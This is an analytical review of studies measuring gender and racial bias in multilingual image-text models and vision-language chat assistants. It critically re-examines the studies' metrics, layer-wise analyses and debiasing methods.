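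*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an image generator. With the same starting noise and otherwise equivalent prompts, the generator produced almost identical pictures for "doctor" and *Doktor*, but the person's apparent gender changed.

Gender-neutral wording also has problems. German writers sometimes join the masculine and feminine forms with an asterisk, but Friedrich and colleagues think this spelling is probably rare in training data. A description such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" avoids the word "accountant" but is harder for a model to interpret. The word for "person" is itself grammatically feminine in German, French and Spanish. For example, Al Sahili and colleagues' Spanish prompts include *una persona deshonesta* ("a dishonest person"), whose feminine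 adjective a model may associate with women.

Grammar also makes it hard to run the same test in every language. Many bias tests compare a sentence about "he" with the same sentence about "she". The survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) describes how the two sentences become identical in Finnish, where both pronouns are *hän*. In strongly gendered languages, swapping one word can change the endings of many others, so the sentences differ in more than gender. Al Sahili and colleagues avoided these problems by taking gender from the photographs. But they used no occupation words, so they did not test the *Doktor* problem directly.

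### How the audit measured bias

The audit used 10,954 FairFace portraits, with about 782 for each combination of gender and race, and 4,934 portraits from PATA, a similar collection with five racial groups. The languages included three without grammatical gender (Turkish, Farsi and Finnish) and three that the researchers considered highly gendered (Spanish, French and Slovenian). They classed Portuguese, Hindi and Xhosa as low-resource, meaning that few training captions are available. Portuguese is an odd choice, since there is so much Portuguese text online.

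The prompts covered three traits. For crime, the researchers translated the 21 labels from OpenAI's 2021 audit, which include "thief" and "criminal". For communion, or warmth, they used pairs such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy", and for agency, pairs such as "powerful" and "powerless". Their main measure compares two groups, A and B:

skew = |p(A) − p(B)| / the smaller of p(A) and p(B)

In their example, a model links 34% of Black faces and 17% of white faces to crime, so the skew is (0.34 − 0.17) / 0.17 = 1. For race, they average the skew over all pairs of groups. Their formula defines p as an average cosine similarity, but their results are much more consistent with p being a share of pictures. This skew differs from the MaxSkew used earlier for search results.

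They also report a symmetric KL divergence, which compares the shares of women and men who get a negative label:

divergence = ½ × [p(women) − p(men)] × [ln (p(women) / p(men)) + ln ((1 − p(men)) / (1 − p(women)))]

For shares of 30% and 20%, the skew is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.027. For shares of 3% and 2%, the skew is still 0.5, but the divergence is only 0.002. A high skew can therefore come from a label that the model rarely uses.

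### Comparison with English-only models

Three of the models have an English-only counterpart in the audit. The table gives the skew on FairFace with English prompts, first for the counterpart and then for the multilingual model.

| Trait | CLIP ViT-L/14 → M-CLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 → NLLB-CLIP | OpenCLIP → CAPIVARA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, crime | 0.23 → 0.87 | 1.19 → 0.07 | 0.45 → 1.00 |
| Gender, communion | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.04 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.31 |
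| Gender, agency | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.02 → 0.00 |
| Race, crime | 5.28 → 0.40 | 1.81 → 2.58 | 1.64 → 0.44 |
| Race, communion | 0.25 → 2.24 | 0.22 → 4.49 | 0.37 → 2.74 |
| Race, agency | 0.16 → 0.04 | 0.59 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.02 |

Al Sahili and colleagues state that every multilingual model has a stronger gender skew than its English-only baseline, but in these figures four of the nine gender scores rose and five fell. Only the skew for race and communion rose in all three models. Even that result calls for caution, because the paper also reports that NLLB-CLIP gave a negative communion label to 0.00% of the FairFace pictures in English, which is hard to reconcile with a skew of 4.49.

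The baselines are uncertain. The paper lists identical gender scores for OpenAI's two CLIP models on FairFace and PATA, probably because of a copying error. It also gives two different image encoders for M-CLIP. If the correct one is ViT-B/32, M-CLIP's gender skew for crime fell from 1.19 to 0.87 instead of rising. In significance tests, the researchers found no clear difference between the multilingual and English-only models they compared, but those tests used at most four pairs of scores.

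### Results in ten languages

This table shows the gender skew for crime on FairFace.

| Language | M-CLIP | NLLB-CLIP | CAPIVARA-CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.87 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Slovenian | 0.08 | 2.12 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Turkish | 1.27 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 3.77 |
| Farsi | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 3.16 |
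| Finnish | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Portuguese | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Xhosa | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.22 | 3.24 |

The language of the prompt matters, but the skew can exaggerate the difference. SigLIP 2's skew in Xhosa was seven times its skew in English, but it gave a crime-related label to only 2.0% of faces when prompted in Xhosa, compared with 18.6% in English. If there were equal numbers of men and women, these figures imply that it labelled about 3.2% of one gender and 0.7% of the other in Xhosa, and 22% and 15% in English, so the gap in percentage points was larger in English.

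The same problem affects the highest race score on FairFace, a skew of 42.12 for crime, also from SigLIP 2 in Xhosa. Only about 215 portraits received a crime-related label, so a few pictures in one racial group could change the score greatly. In Finnish, SigLIP 2's race and gender skews were both just 0.21 because it gave nearly everyone a crime-related label (85.4% of the faces), which a user would hardly consider fair.

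The Turkish results are better evidence of a large gender gap. SigLIP 2's divergence for crime was 0.41, the highest of any model and language on FairFace. Combined with the skew of 3.77, this implies that the model gave a crime-related label to roughly 10% of the women and 48% of the men. On PATA, its gender skew for crime was also far higher in Turkish (19.52) than in English (1.66), while in Xhosa it was lower than in English (0.82).

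Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that highly gendered languages consistently increase bias, but the gender scores for crime don't support this. SigLIP 2 averaged 0.59 in the gendered languages (Spanish, French and Slovenian) and 2.38 in the three languages without grammatical gender. M-CLIP averaged 0.11 and 0.51 respectively. The only significant effect of grammar on the crime scores was on M-CLIP's race skew on FairFace, which averaged 0.40 in the gendered languages and 0.20 in the others. The tests found no significant difference between low-resource and high-resource languages, but each group contained only three languages.

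### Did English stereotypes carry across?

According to Al Sahili and colleagues, the shared encoders of NLLB-CLIP and SigLIP 2 carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender, while loosely coupled designs largely avoided this. They report that NLLB-CLIP's gender skew for crime averages 3.11 across Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, but the scores in their table average 0.32. The model's skew for crime in English was only 0.07, so it had little of this bias to carry into other languages.

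SigLIP 2's average of 2.38 matches the table, but it is more than five times the English score. If the model had only transferred an English association, the scores should be closer to the English one. Something else must have strengthened the association in Turkish and Farsi, such as the captions in those languages or the wording of the prompts. The loosely coupled models, M-CLIP and CAPIVARA-CLIP, also had a higher skew in Turkish than in English.

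Transfer from English is still likely, and M-CLIP is arguably the clearest case because it is trained to copy English embeddings. NLLB-CLIP and CAPIVARA-CLIP learned from translated English captions, which keep the original pairings of words and pictures. But the size of a skew can't show where an association came from. A better test would check whether the same words are associated with the same gender in English and Turkish, and compare the result with that of a model trained only on captions written by Turkish speakers.

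SigLIP 2 did have low skews for some traits. Its gender skew for agency on FairFace was at most 0.14 in nine of the ten languages, and its race skew for communion was significantly lower than NLLB-CLIP's on both image sets. The audit cannot show whether SigLIP 2's filtered training data caused these low skews. A remedy for a single language may be easier to test. Al Sahili and colleagues report that *FairPIVARA* cut four kinds of bias in a Portuguese version of CLIP by as much as 98% without hurting accuracy.

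### Training data, translation and racial categories

The four models differ in much more than how they share an encoder. NLLB-CLIP's developers adapted it with 106,000 images, while SigLIP 2 learned from 10 billion, and their image encoders differ too. In their earlier audit of English models, Al Sahili and colleagues found that the source of the training data mattered most. To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would need to train both designs on the same captions with the same image encoder.

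Comparing languages within one model avoids this problem but depends on accurate translations. The researchers translated the prompts with OpenAI's o3 model and asked one bilingual person per language to rate the translations. The French, Turkish and Farsi translations were rated highly. In Xhosa, 14 of the 45 prompts were rated "inaccurate" or "mostly inaccurate", the two lowest ratings, so the Xhosa scores may partly reflect bad translations.

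Even a correct translation can change what a bias test measures. The Turkish prompt for "dishonest" literally means "not honest", and *Disparities in Negation Understanding Across Languages in Vision-Language Models* describes how these models tend to overlook negation. A model that overlooks the negation would treat the prompts for honest and dishonest people almost alike. Machine translation can also add gender to the training captions. A study of Nepali and English in the *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* found that existing translation systems often reinforced gender stereotypes, though large language models did so less.

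Translated prompts may also differ from what people would write. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier version of M-CLIP on matching captions to 1,000 pictures. Compared with English captions, accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower with German captions translated from English and 22.9 points lower with captions that German speakers had written from the pictures. An audit based on translated English prompts could therefore miss biases that appear in ordinary searches.

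Racial categories are even harder to translate. "Latino" is largely a US category, and it doesn't mean the same thing to someone searching in Spanish in Madrid or in Portuguese in São Paulo. South Africa, where most Xhosa speakers live, has long used "Coloured" as a separate category, which neither FairFace nor PATA includes. These mismatches could distort the crime scores. When a translated racial label matches the faces poorly, the model is more likely to choose "thief" or "criminal" instead, as may have happened with white faces in OpenAI's audit.

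## Chat assistants shown a worker whose gender is hidden

CLIP and other dual encoders must score every label, but a chat assistant can avoid naming a gender by writing "a person". Its answers may therefore look neutral even if the calculation behind them is skewed. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, asked four assistants about workers whose faces were missing or hidden, then examined the models' internal representations. They conclude that the models often encode a female association yet answer "male", and that the bias originates in the image encoder. Their evidence is much stronger for the male answers than for the origin of the bias.

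### Neutral descriptions and male guesses

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 60 pictures of faceless or obscured people for each of 15 occupations. One person checked the pictures and discarded any with visible signs of gender. The researchers tested four models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. All four are open-weight, which means anyone can download them and inspect their calculations. For each picture, the researchers gave each model an open prompt, "Describe what this person is doing", and a forced-choice prompt that asked for a one-word guess, male or female.

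Both Qwen models and InternVL almost always described the workers in neutral terms. LLaVA mentioned gender more often, describing 80% of delivery drivers and 57% of maids and cleaners as male. The forced guesses were much more skewed. The table shows how often each model called the worker male, next to the share of women in that occupation in the United States.

| Occupation | Women in the job | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
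|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker, firefighter, delivery driver | 5–8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Chef | 26% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Waiter | 70% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Librarian | 85% | 63% | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Maid or cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
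| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

Women hold at least 85% of the jobs in the last seven occupations, but the models called these workers male 65% of the time on average. Makeup artists were the only workers that all four models mostly called female. Three models did so for nurses and two for preschool teachers.

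Guessing the more common gender, as the early captioning models may have done, would produce "female" for all seven of these occupations, so that strategy does not explain these guesses. Every model also called more pilots than hairdressers female, contrary to the job statistics.

The pictures may be part of the reason. Image generators also default to men, so Gemini may have drawn people with male-looking hair or shoulders that the checker did not count as signs of gender. The paper gives no figures for how people would answer the forced question about the same pictures, which would show how ambiguous the pictures are.

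The wording of the prompt also affects which gender a model assigns. In its open descriptions, LLaVA called 27% of the hairdressers female and 8% male, but when forced to choose it called 97% of them male. In another test, the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to list visual cues before guessing. For a florist, it wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women", added that the job is not gender-specific, and guessed male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret this as the model overriding a learned stereotype. But nothing in the written reasoning supports "male", so the text may not describe what produced the guess.

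### Scoring an image token

The language model in a chat assistant receives a picture as visual tokens, each representing one patch, and every layer updates the tokens' numerical values. Marin-Llobet and colleagues developed the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS) to measure whether a token leans towards female or male words at a given layer.

1. Compile equal lists of female words, such as "mother" and "actress", and male words, such as "father" and "actor", and compute the model's embedding of each word.
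2. Run a picture through the model and record the numbers for each visual token at the chosen layer.
3. Project each token into the space of text embeddings with a method called LatentLens.
4. Find the 20 gendered words with the highest cosine similarity to the token. Count each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and take the average.
5. Average the scores of the 5% of tokens that lean most strongly in either direction.

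If 14 of a token's nearest words are female and six are male, its score is (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4. The score of a picture with 400 tokens is the average of its 20 strongest token scores. If 15 of those are 0.6 and five are −0.4, the picture scores (15 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4) / 20 = 0.35, which is female-leaning.

The measure passed several checks. The researchers scored the same kitchen with nobody in it, with a man, with a woman and with both. The empty kitchen scored near zero, and in the others the male score appeared on the man and the female score on the woman. Ten pictures without people had an average score of 0.001. Randomly swapping the gender labels on the words removed 98% of the signal, and using 10 or 50 neighbours instead of 20 changed the measured gender gap by less than 15%.

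The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise gender from the visual tokens of 200 pictures in which it was visible. On the ambiguous pictures, the classifier's results correlated with LALS at 0.52, so the two measures share about a quarter of their variation. The researchers expected only partial agreement, because the classifier learned from obvious cues that the ambiguous pictures lack.

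When the worker's gender is hidden, a female score for a florist has to come from the surroundings, clothing and colours, and the strongest tokens could be on the flowers. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model has identified the person as a woman. This matters for the claim that the models encode one thing and output another, because a model can associate florists' shops with women and encode this particular person as male without contradiction.

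### Three patterns across the layers

Marin-Llobet and colleagues sorted the occupations by whether the score leaned male or female in the middle of the network and by which forced guess was more common across the four models.

| Middle layers | Forced guess | Examples | What happens towards the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Male | Firefighter, construction worker, cleaner | The score stays male and often becomes more so |
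| Female | Female | Nurse, makeup artist | The score falls from its peak but stays female |
| Female | Male | Florist, hairdresser, preschool teacher | The score falls sharply, sometimes becoming male |

No occupation that leaned male in the middle layers came out female. The researchers describe the late layers as an asymmetric filter that lets male associations through and suppresses female ones. The pattern appeared in all four models but was milder in LLaVA, where female scores shrank towards zero without becoming male. Some occupations fall in different rows despite similar results. Across the four models, nurses were called male 43% of the time and preschool teachers 53%.

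The filter is also unlikely to cause the male answers, at least in the last layer. The model generates its answer at the end of the prompt, and at each layer that position can draw on the visual tokens from the layer before. Nothing uses the visual tokens after the last layer, so a drop in that layer cannot affect the answer.

### Removing and adding a gender direction

Two experiments tested whether the middle layers influence the answer. In the first, the researchers averaged Qwen2-VL's embeddings of female words, subtracted the average for male words and rescaled the result to length 1. This gives a gender direction, d. At layer 16, they removed that direction from every visual token:

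new token = token − (token · d) × d

This deletes the gender component, as in the earlier example with CLIP's embeddings, but without rescaling what remains. They used 20 pictures per occupation.

| Occupation | Called female before | Called female after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

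The second experiment used pictures of visibly female and male people to compute a female direction, then added it to the visual tokens for three occupations that leaned female internally but that the models' answers mostly called male. In Qwen2-VL, adding enough of it in the middle layers raised the share called female from about 22% to 100%. In LLaVA, the share reached about 97%. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Adding the female direction in the late layers did not change the answers, but activations are larger there, so the addition was proportionally smaller.

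Together, these results are good evidence that gender information in the middle layers affects the forced guess. The details are less certain, because the change for librarians amounts to two pictures out of 20 and the random control applied only to the second experiment. Removing the gender direction also made "male" more common for pilots, which is puzzling because the researchers report no female lean for any male-stereotyped occupation.

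The models may answer "male" unless the visual tokens carry enough evidence for "female", a simpler explanation than a filter that would fit most of these results. On the paper's normalised scale, female scores peaked at 50% to 80% for nurses and makeup artists, but levelled off at about 25% to 40% for the occupations where the models answered "male". A threshold between those ranges would produce all three patterns and explain why removing gender information leads to more male answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to the human habit of assuming that an unspecified person is male.

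### Does the bias begin in the image encoder?

The researchers ran four tests to trace the associations and rule out artefacts.

- **Colour.** They changed the colour of one item of clothing and kept the rest of the picture the same. A pink hat roughly halved the male score of construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female score of nurses compared with blue ones.
- **Tuning.** The version of Qwen2-VL from before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, showed the same patterns with a milder late drop. Tuning therefore seems to strengthen the pattern without creating it.
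- **Text alone.** When they gave Qwen2-VL only the names of occupations, the female scores of "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" rose in the late layers instead of falling.
- **Real photographs.** With ten photographs per condition, the scores followed a similar path across the layers to those for the generated pictures. The correlation was 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses, but the second was not statistically significant, and the nurse photographs included doctors.

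The paper concludes from the difference between pictures and text that the associations originate in the vision encoder and not in the language model. This doesn't follow, because LALS measures tokens inside the language model, after the vision encoder has finished. The late drop happens in the language model, so the encoder can at most supply input that leads to it. The language model may process visual tokens differently from words. The two inputs also differ in content, since the word "florist" names an occupation and a patch of a picture may show part of an apron.

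The colour test shows that visual cues change the associations, and those cues have to pass through the encoder. SigLIP tended to match random images to "men", so a male default can also exist without a chat assistant's language model. The GLIP study also attributed more bias to images than to text, but in an object detector. None of these results shows which part of a chat assistant leads it to answer "male" on weak evidence.

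Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the layers of chat assistants and found the strongest effects in the language model. They asked whether a photograph showed, for example, a male nurse or a female nurse, and mixed one layer's activity from one run into a second. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the change in the answer and the image-encoder layers for about 35%. In InstructBLIP-7B, the last language layer accounted for 50% and the image-encoder layers for almost none, but the image layers dominated when the question did not name an occupation.

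This is weak evidence against the bias originating in the image encoder, because the study changed gender in the question and not in the picture. LLaVA's image encoder does not receive the question, so its activity should be identical in both runs, which makes the 35% hard to interpret.

A more direct test would combine the same encoder with different language models. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built nine suitable models from three image encoders and three language models. They froze both parts and trained only the connector between them. Asking these models about workers whose gender is hidden could show whether the male default depends on the encoder, the language model or the combination.

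### How much depends on LatentLens

Every LALS score also depends on LatentLens, the method used in the third step. Krojer and colleagues ran almost 3 million picture captions through each language model and stored its representations of the words in context. To interpret a visual token, LatentLens finds the words whose stored representations are most similar to it. For example, a patch showing a building might match "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. On average across 15 models and all the layers studied, an AI judge found 68% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 24% and 32% with two older methods.

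In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced drops in interpretability at some depths in three models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, to "hub neighbours". These are a few stored words that become the closest match for most visual tokens whatever the picture shows. Rescaling the numbers removed the hubs, and interpretability then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers, which could change how the late layers look.

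Hubs could produce the same pattern as an asymmetric filter. Suppose a florist scores 0.4 and a firefighter −0.4 in the middle layers. If half of every token's nearest words later become the same male words, the florist's score falls to 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the firefighter's to 0.5 × (−0.4) − 0.5 = −0.7. It would look as if the female association had vanished and the male one had grown, although the information about each picture had not changed. Neither team has tested whether this happens in LALS. A simple check would be to compute last-layer scores for pictures without people, since hubs would push those scores away from zero too.

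Marin-Llobet and colleagues say they have not tested how sensitive LALS is to the projection, but note that the classifier and the direction they removed do not depend on the projection. This supports the finding that the middle layers contain gender information, but leaves the late drop uncertain.

### A guess that few users would ask for

The forced-choice prompt rules out "I can't tell", which is the right answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues respond that they use the prompt as a controlled probe, not as a model of real use. Their practical concern is systems that reuse a model's embeddings for image search, ranking or screening. These systems don't generate sentences, so a neutral answer offers no protection.

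The researchers made a first attempt to test this by finding which clearly gendered reference pictures were closest to each ambiguous one. For florists and preschool teachers, about 70% to 80% of the nearest pictures showed women, while for construction workers almost none did. A search system might therefore reproduce occupational stereotypes instead of the male default. But the female reference pictures showed indoor service work and the male ones outdoor physical work, so the pictures may have matched on setting rather than gender. The researchers call the result preliminary.

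The male default sometimes appears even when a model isn't forced to guess the worker's gender, as in LLaVA's descriptions of cleaners. The other three models show little sign of it in ordinary descriptions.

### Fairness in the last ten layers

Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, also found a late change, but with a different measure. They asked models which gender would do a better job in a given occupation, with pictures as an optional reference, and allowed neutral answers such as "both" and "equal". Their fairness score is the share of neutral answers. When they read out an answer at each of the last ten layers, the score fluctuated, peaked before the final layer and then dropped suddenly.

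This resembles the late drop in LALS, but losing neutral answers is different from losing female associations. Lan and colleagues place the peak in the "intermediate" layers, although their graphs cover only the last ten layers.

They also found that a model can answer neutrally while still favoring one gender in its probabilities. On gender questions from one dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave neutral answers 75% of the time. But its probabilities for "male" and "female" diverged from an even split by an average of 0.116, as much as a split of about 74% to 26% would.

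Their remedy, RES-FAIR, sorts the signals that each layer passes on by whether they lead to a neutral or a gendered answer. It averages each kind into a direction, then removes the biased direction and strengthens the fair one, without retraining the model. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, neutral answers rose from 75% to 86%, and the divergence fell to 0.027, equivalent to a split of about 62% to 38%. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed, from 80.12% to 80.01%. That is surprising, because the published formula would keep only the part of each representation that lies along the fair direction and discard the rest. The code may differ from the formula.

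### Switching off gender features

In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) try to isolate gender in the encoder itself, using a method called DebiasLens.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's output. This small network rewrites each embedding as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from the list.
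2. Find features that are active for at least 90% of the pictures of one group, such as women, but do not reach that level for any other group. Choose the strongest for each group.
3. Set those features to zero and reconstruct the embedding.
4. Mix 60% of the reconstruction with 40% of the original, because the reconstruction alone loses too much other information.

The researchers asked InternVL2-8B yes-or-no questions about the skills, traits and occupations of people in pictures. DebiasLens reduced the share of questions with significantly different answers for men and women by 40% to 50%. On a separate test that includes questions with no definite answer, accuracy on gender rose from 83.8% to 86.7%. But the model's perception score fell by about 2%, and its reasoning score fell by 11%.

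Switching off the gender features may do little to reduce gender skew. When An and colleagues tested this on CLIP's image encoder, the skew in search results was 13.9 with the gender features off and 14.1 with random features off. A similar test without the autoencoder gave 18.8, so almost all of the improvement seems to come from reconstructing the embedding. The age and race features did much better than random ones, and the gender features were more specific in the text encoder.

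DebiasLens also leaves most of the gender information in place. A classifier could still identify gender from the mixed embeddings 95.2% of the time, down from 95.9%. The bias could therefore return when another system uses the same embeddings.

Nobody has tried either remedy on the hidden workers. Removing gender features more thoroughly could make the forced guesses worse, since Qwen2-VL called more nurses male after its gender direction was removed. Adding a female direction doesn't solve the problem either, because it made the model call nearly everyone female.

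## Twenty-two chat assistants judging people, and the dispute over the tests

Most photographs of people show signs of gender, and an assistant may judge the person differently because of them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, tested 22 open assistants for this by showing them photographs of men and women and asking questions that a photograph can't answer, such as whether the person is arrogant or can work under pressure. All 22 treated men and women differently on many of the questions, often in women's favour. Other researchers have since found two problems with such tests. Small changes to a picture's background can greatly change the measured bias, and newer assistants decline to answer most of the questions.

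### Comparing the chance of a "yes"

Girrbach and colleagues used 5,000 pictures of adults from four existing collections, with equal numbers of men and women, and cropped wider scenes around the person. Because a uniform could reveal someone's job, they asked another model, InternVL2-40B, whether each picture showed a particular job, and dropped the picture if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.25.

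The questions covered 20 personality traits, 21 skills and 40 occupations, with 648 possible wordings for each of these three groups. The assistant had to choose "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers read the probability it gave to "yes" and compared the averages:

gap = average p(yes) for pictures of men − average p(yes) for pictures of women

They counted a gap as bias if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in a thousand. An assistant's overall score is the share of traits, skills or occupations with such a gap.

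This score shows how many gaps there are, but not their size. Suppose an assistant gives "arrogant" an average probability of 0.22 for 2,500 men and 0.20 for 2,500 women, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The standard error of the gap is 0.2 × √(2 / 2,500) = 0.0057, so a gap of 0.02 is 3.5 standard errors wide and counts as bias just as much as a gap of 0.30 would.

### What the assistants thought of men and women

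Every assistant had significant gaps on more than 65% of the personality traits, and two had them on 95%. The assistants were more likely to call men moody, arrogant, stubborn and irritable. Overall, they were more likely to attribute positive traits to women, with exceptions such as "humble", which they attributed more often to men.

The results for skills also favoured women. Among the strongest gaps, five skills leaned female (communicating effectively, maintaining consistency, multitasking, planning and following protocols) and two leaned male (leading and working under pressure). But those two matter a great deal for senior jobs, so an employer who used these answers to fill a management post might still prefer the men.

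The pattern only partly matches human stereotypes. Psychologists find that people tend to associate men with agency, such as taking charge, and women with concern for others. Planning and multitasking are agentic skills, yet the assistants linked them with women. Girrbach and colleagues also found that the assistants did not link working independently with men, although people do.

The assistants' answers about occupations followed the US job market much more closely. They leaned towards men for construction workers and carpenters, where women hold fewer than 5% of jobs, and towards women for hairdressers and nurses. This is consistent with the earlier result that assistants call most hairdressers male when the picture hides their gender. The earlier test measured the default answer, while this one measured how the answer changes between pictures of men and pictures of women.

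The occupation results also suggest that the language model affects bias. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Mistral had significant gaps on 72% of occupations, while the same-size version built on Vicuna was among the least biased assistants in the study. Newer and more capable assistants generally had more occupational gaps, which surprised the researchers. The scoring may partly explain this, because small gaps are easier to detect when a model's answers vary less at random.

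For almost all these questions, "unsure" is the right answer, whatever the person's gender. The assistants chose it only 9% to 31% of the time on average, depending on the model family.

### Five attempts at a remedy

Girrbach and colleagues tried five ways of reducing the gaps in five of the assistants. Four of the methods used the same error measure:

error = |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

The table gives averages for the five assistants. The last two columns show the relative change on MMBench and MME, two general tests of how well a model understands pictures.

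| Method | What it changes | Traits with a gap | Skills with a gap | Occupations with a gap | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 86% | 48% | 56% | | |
| Prompt engineering | Adds an instruction not to judge people by appearance | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% |
| Prompt tuning | Adds 20 trainable embeddings to the prompt | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% |
| Pruning | Deletes 10% of the language model | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% |
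| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the language model's layers | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains small additions to those layers | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% |

Prompt tuning nearly eliminated the gaps but ruined the assistants' general performance, while prompt engineering had little effect on either. Fine-tuning was the best compromise. Both versions of it removed more than half of the skill gaps and preserved at least three-quarters of the general scores. Fine-tuning may work better because it can make many small adjustments throughout the model, whereas prompt tuning adjusts only a short prefix placed before every question, and pruning deletes whole components that also serve other purposes.

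The researchers trained the assistants on half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested them on the other half, so the benefit extended to questions not used in training. Fine-tuning almost removed the skill and occupation gaps in InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five, but it made the bias worse in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased.

The error measure also has a weakness, because it rewards an assistant for giving "yes" and "no" equal probability, which is not the same as answering that it can't tell. In the paper's examples, fine-tuned assistants give all three answers nearly equal probability. An assistant can treat men and women alike while still guessing at random whether a stranger is arrogant.

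### Does a picture make the bias worse?

A user can describe someone in words or upload a photograph. If the photograph leads to more biased answers, safety training on text is not enough. Three studies have compared the two, all using at least some synthetic pictures.

In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of people doing everyday activities and joined them in pairs. They asked assistants questions such as which of two people to hire as a cook. They also asked one assistant, Llama 3.2, the questions without the pictures. Adding the pictures made it choose British, Scottish, European and Hispanic people more often, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people less often. The researchers conclude that vision biases the model against Asians.

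That conclusion holds only if the text-only rate was fair, since being chosen less often with pictures than without them is not unfair in itself. Across the three assistants in the study, people labelled "Asian" were chosen more often than those labelled "Caucasian" when pictures were present. The comparison between choices with and without pictures shows that pictures change who gets chosen, but it covers only one assistant, and the published results concern nationality and ethnicity, not gender.

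*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 assistants on questions that involve judging people by appearance alone, such as who looks more trustworthy. The people pictured varied in gender, age, race, clothing, facial expression and details such as tattoos. An assistant scored a point for declining to judge. For the text-only version, the researchers used Gemini to combine each picture's content and the question into one sentence.

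Ten of the 13 assistants did worse with the picture, and three did better. The changes ranged from −34.3 to +12.4 percentage points and averaged about −12. The two versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering fell the most. Adding the reported falls back to their scores with pictures gives their scores without pictures, which can then be compared with those of the ordinary versions.

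| Assistant | Declined to judge, text only | Declined to judge, with picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 47.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning | 44.7% | 14.6% |

The reasoning versions were about as cautious as the ordinary ones with text, but much less cautious with pictures. This may be because a sentence mentioning someone's race or tattoos resembles the bias questions used in safety training, while a photograph paired with an innocent-sounding question does not.

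Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, made the most thorough comparison. They started from BBQ, a text benchmark that describes two people without saying which of them fits the question. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which was the secretary. The right answer is "unknown". The researchers made ten pictures for each of 12,640 such scenarios, which cover gender, race, age and four other categories. They matched the two people on age, gender and race, unless that attribute was the one being tested.

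All 23 assistants abstained less often with pictures. The average fell from 79% to 50%, a drop of 29 percentage points.

| Assistant | Abstained, text only | Abstained, picture only | Abstained, picture and neutral description of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.0% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.8% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 95.6% | 54.2% | 56.4% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 91.7% | 78.5% | 85.0% |
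| InternVL3.5-38B | 90.9% | 38.4% | 52.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

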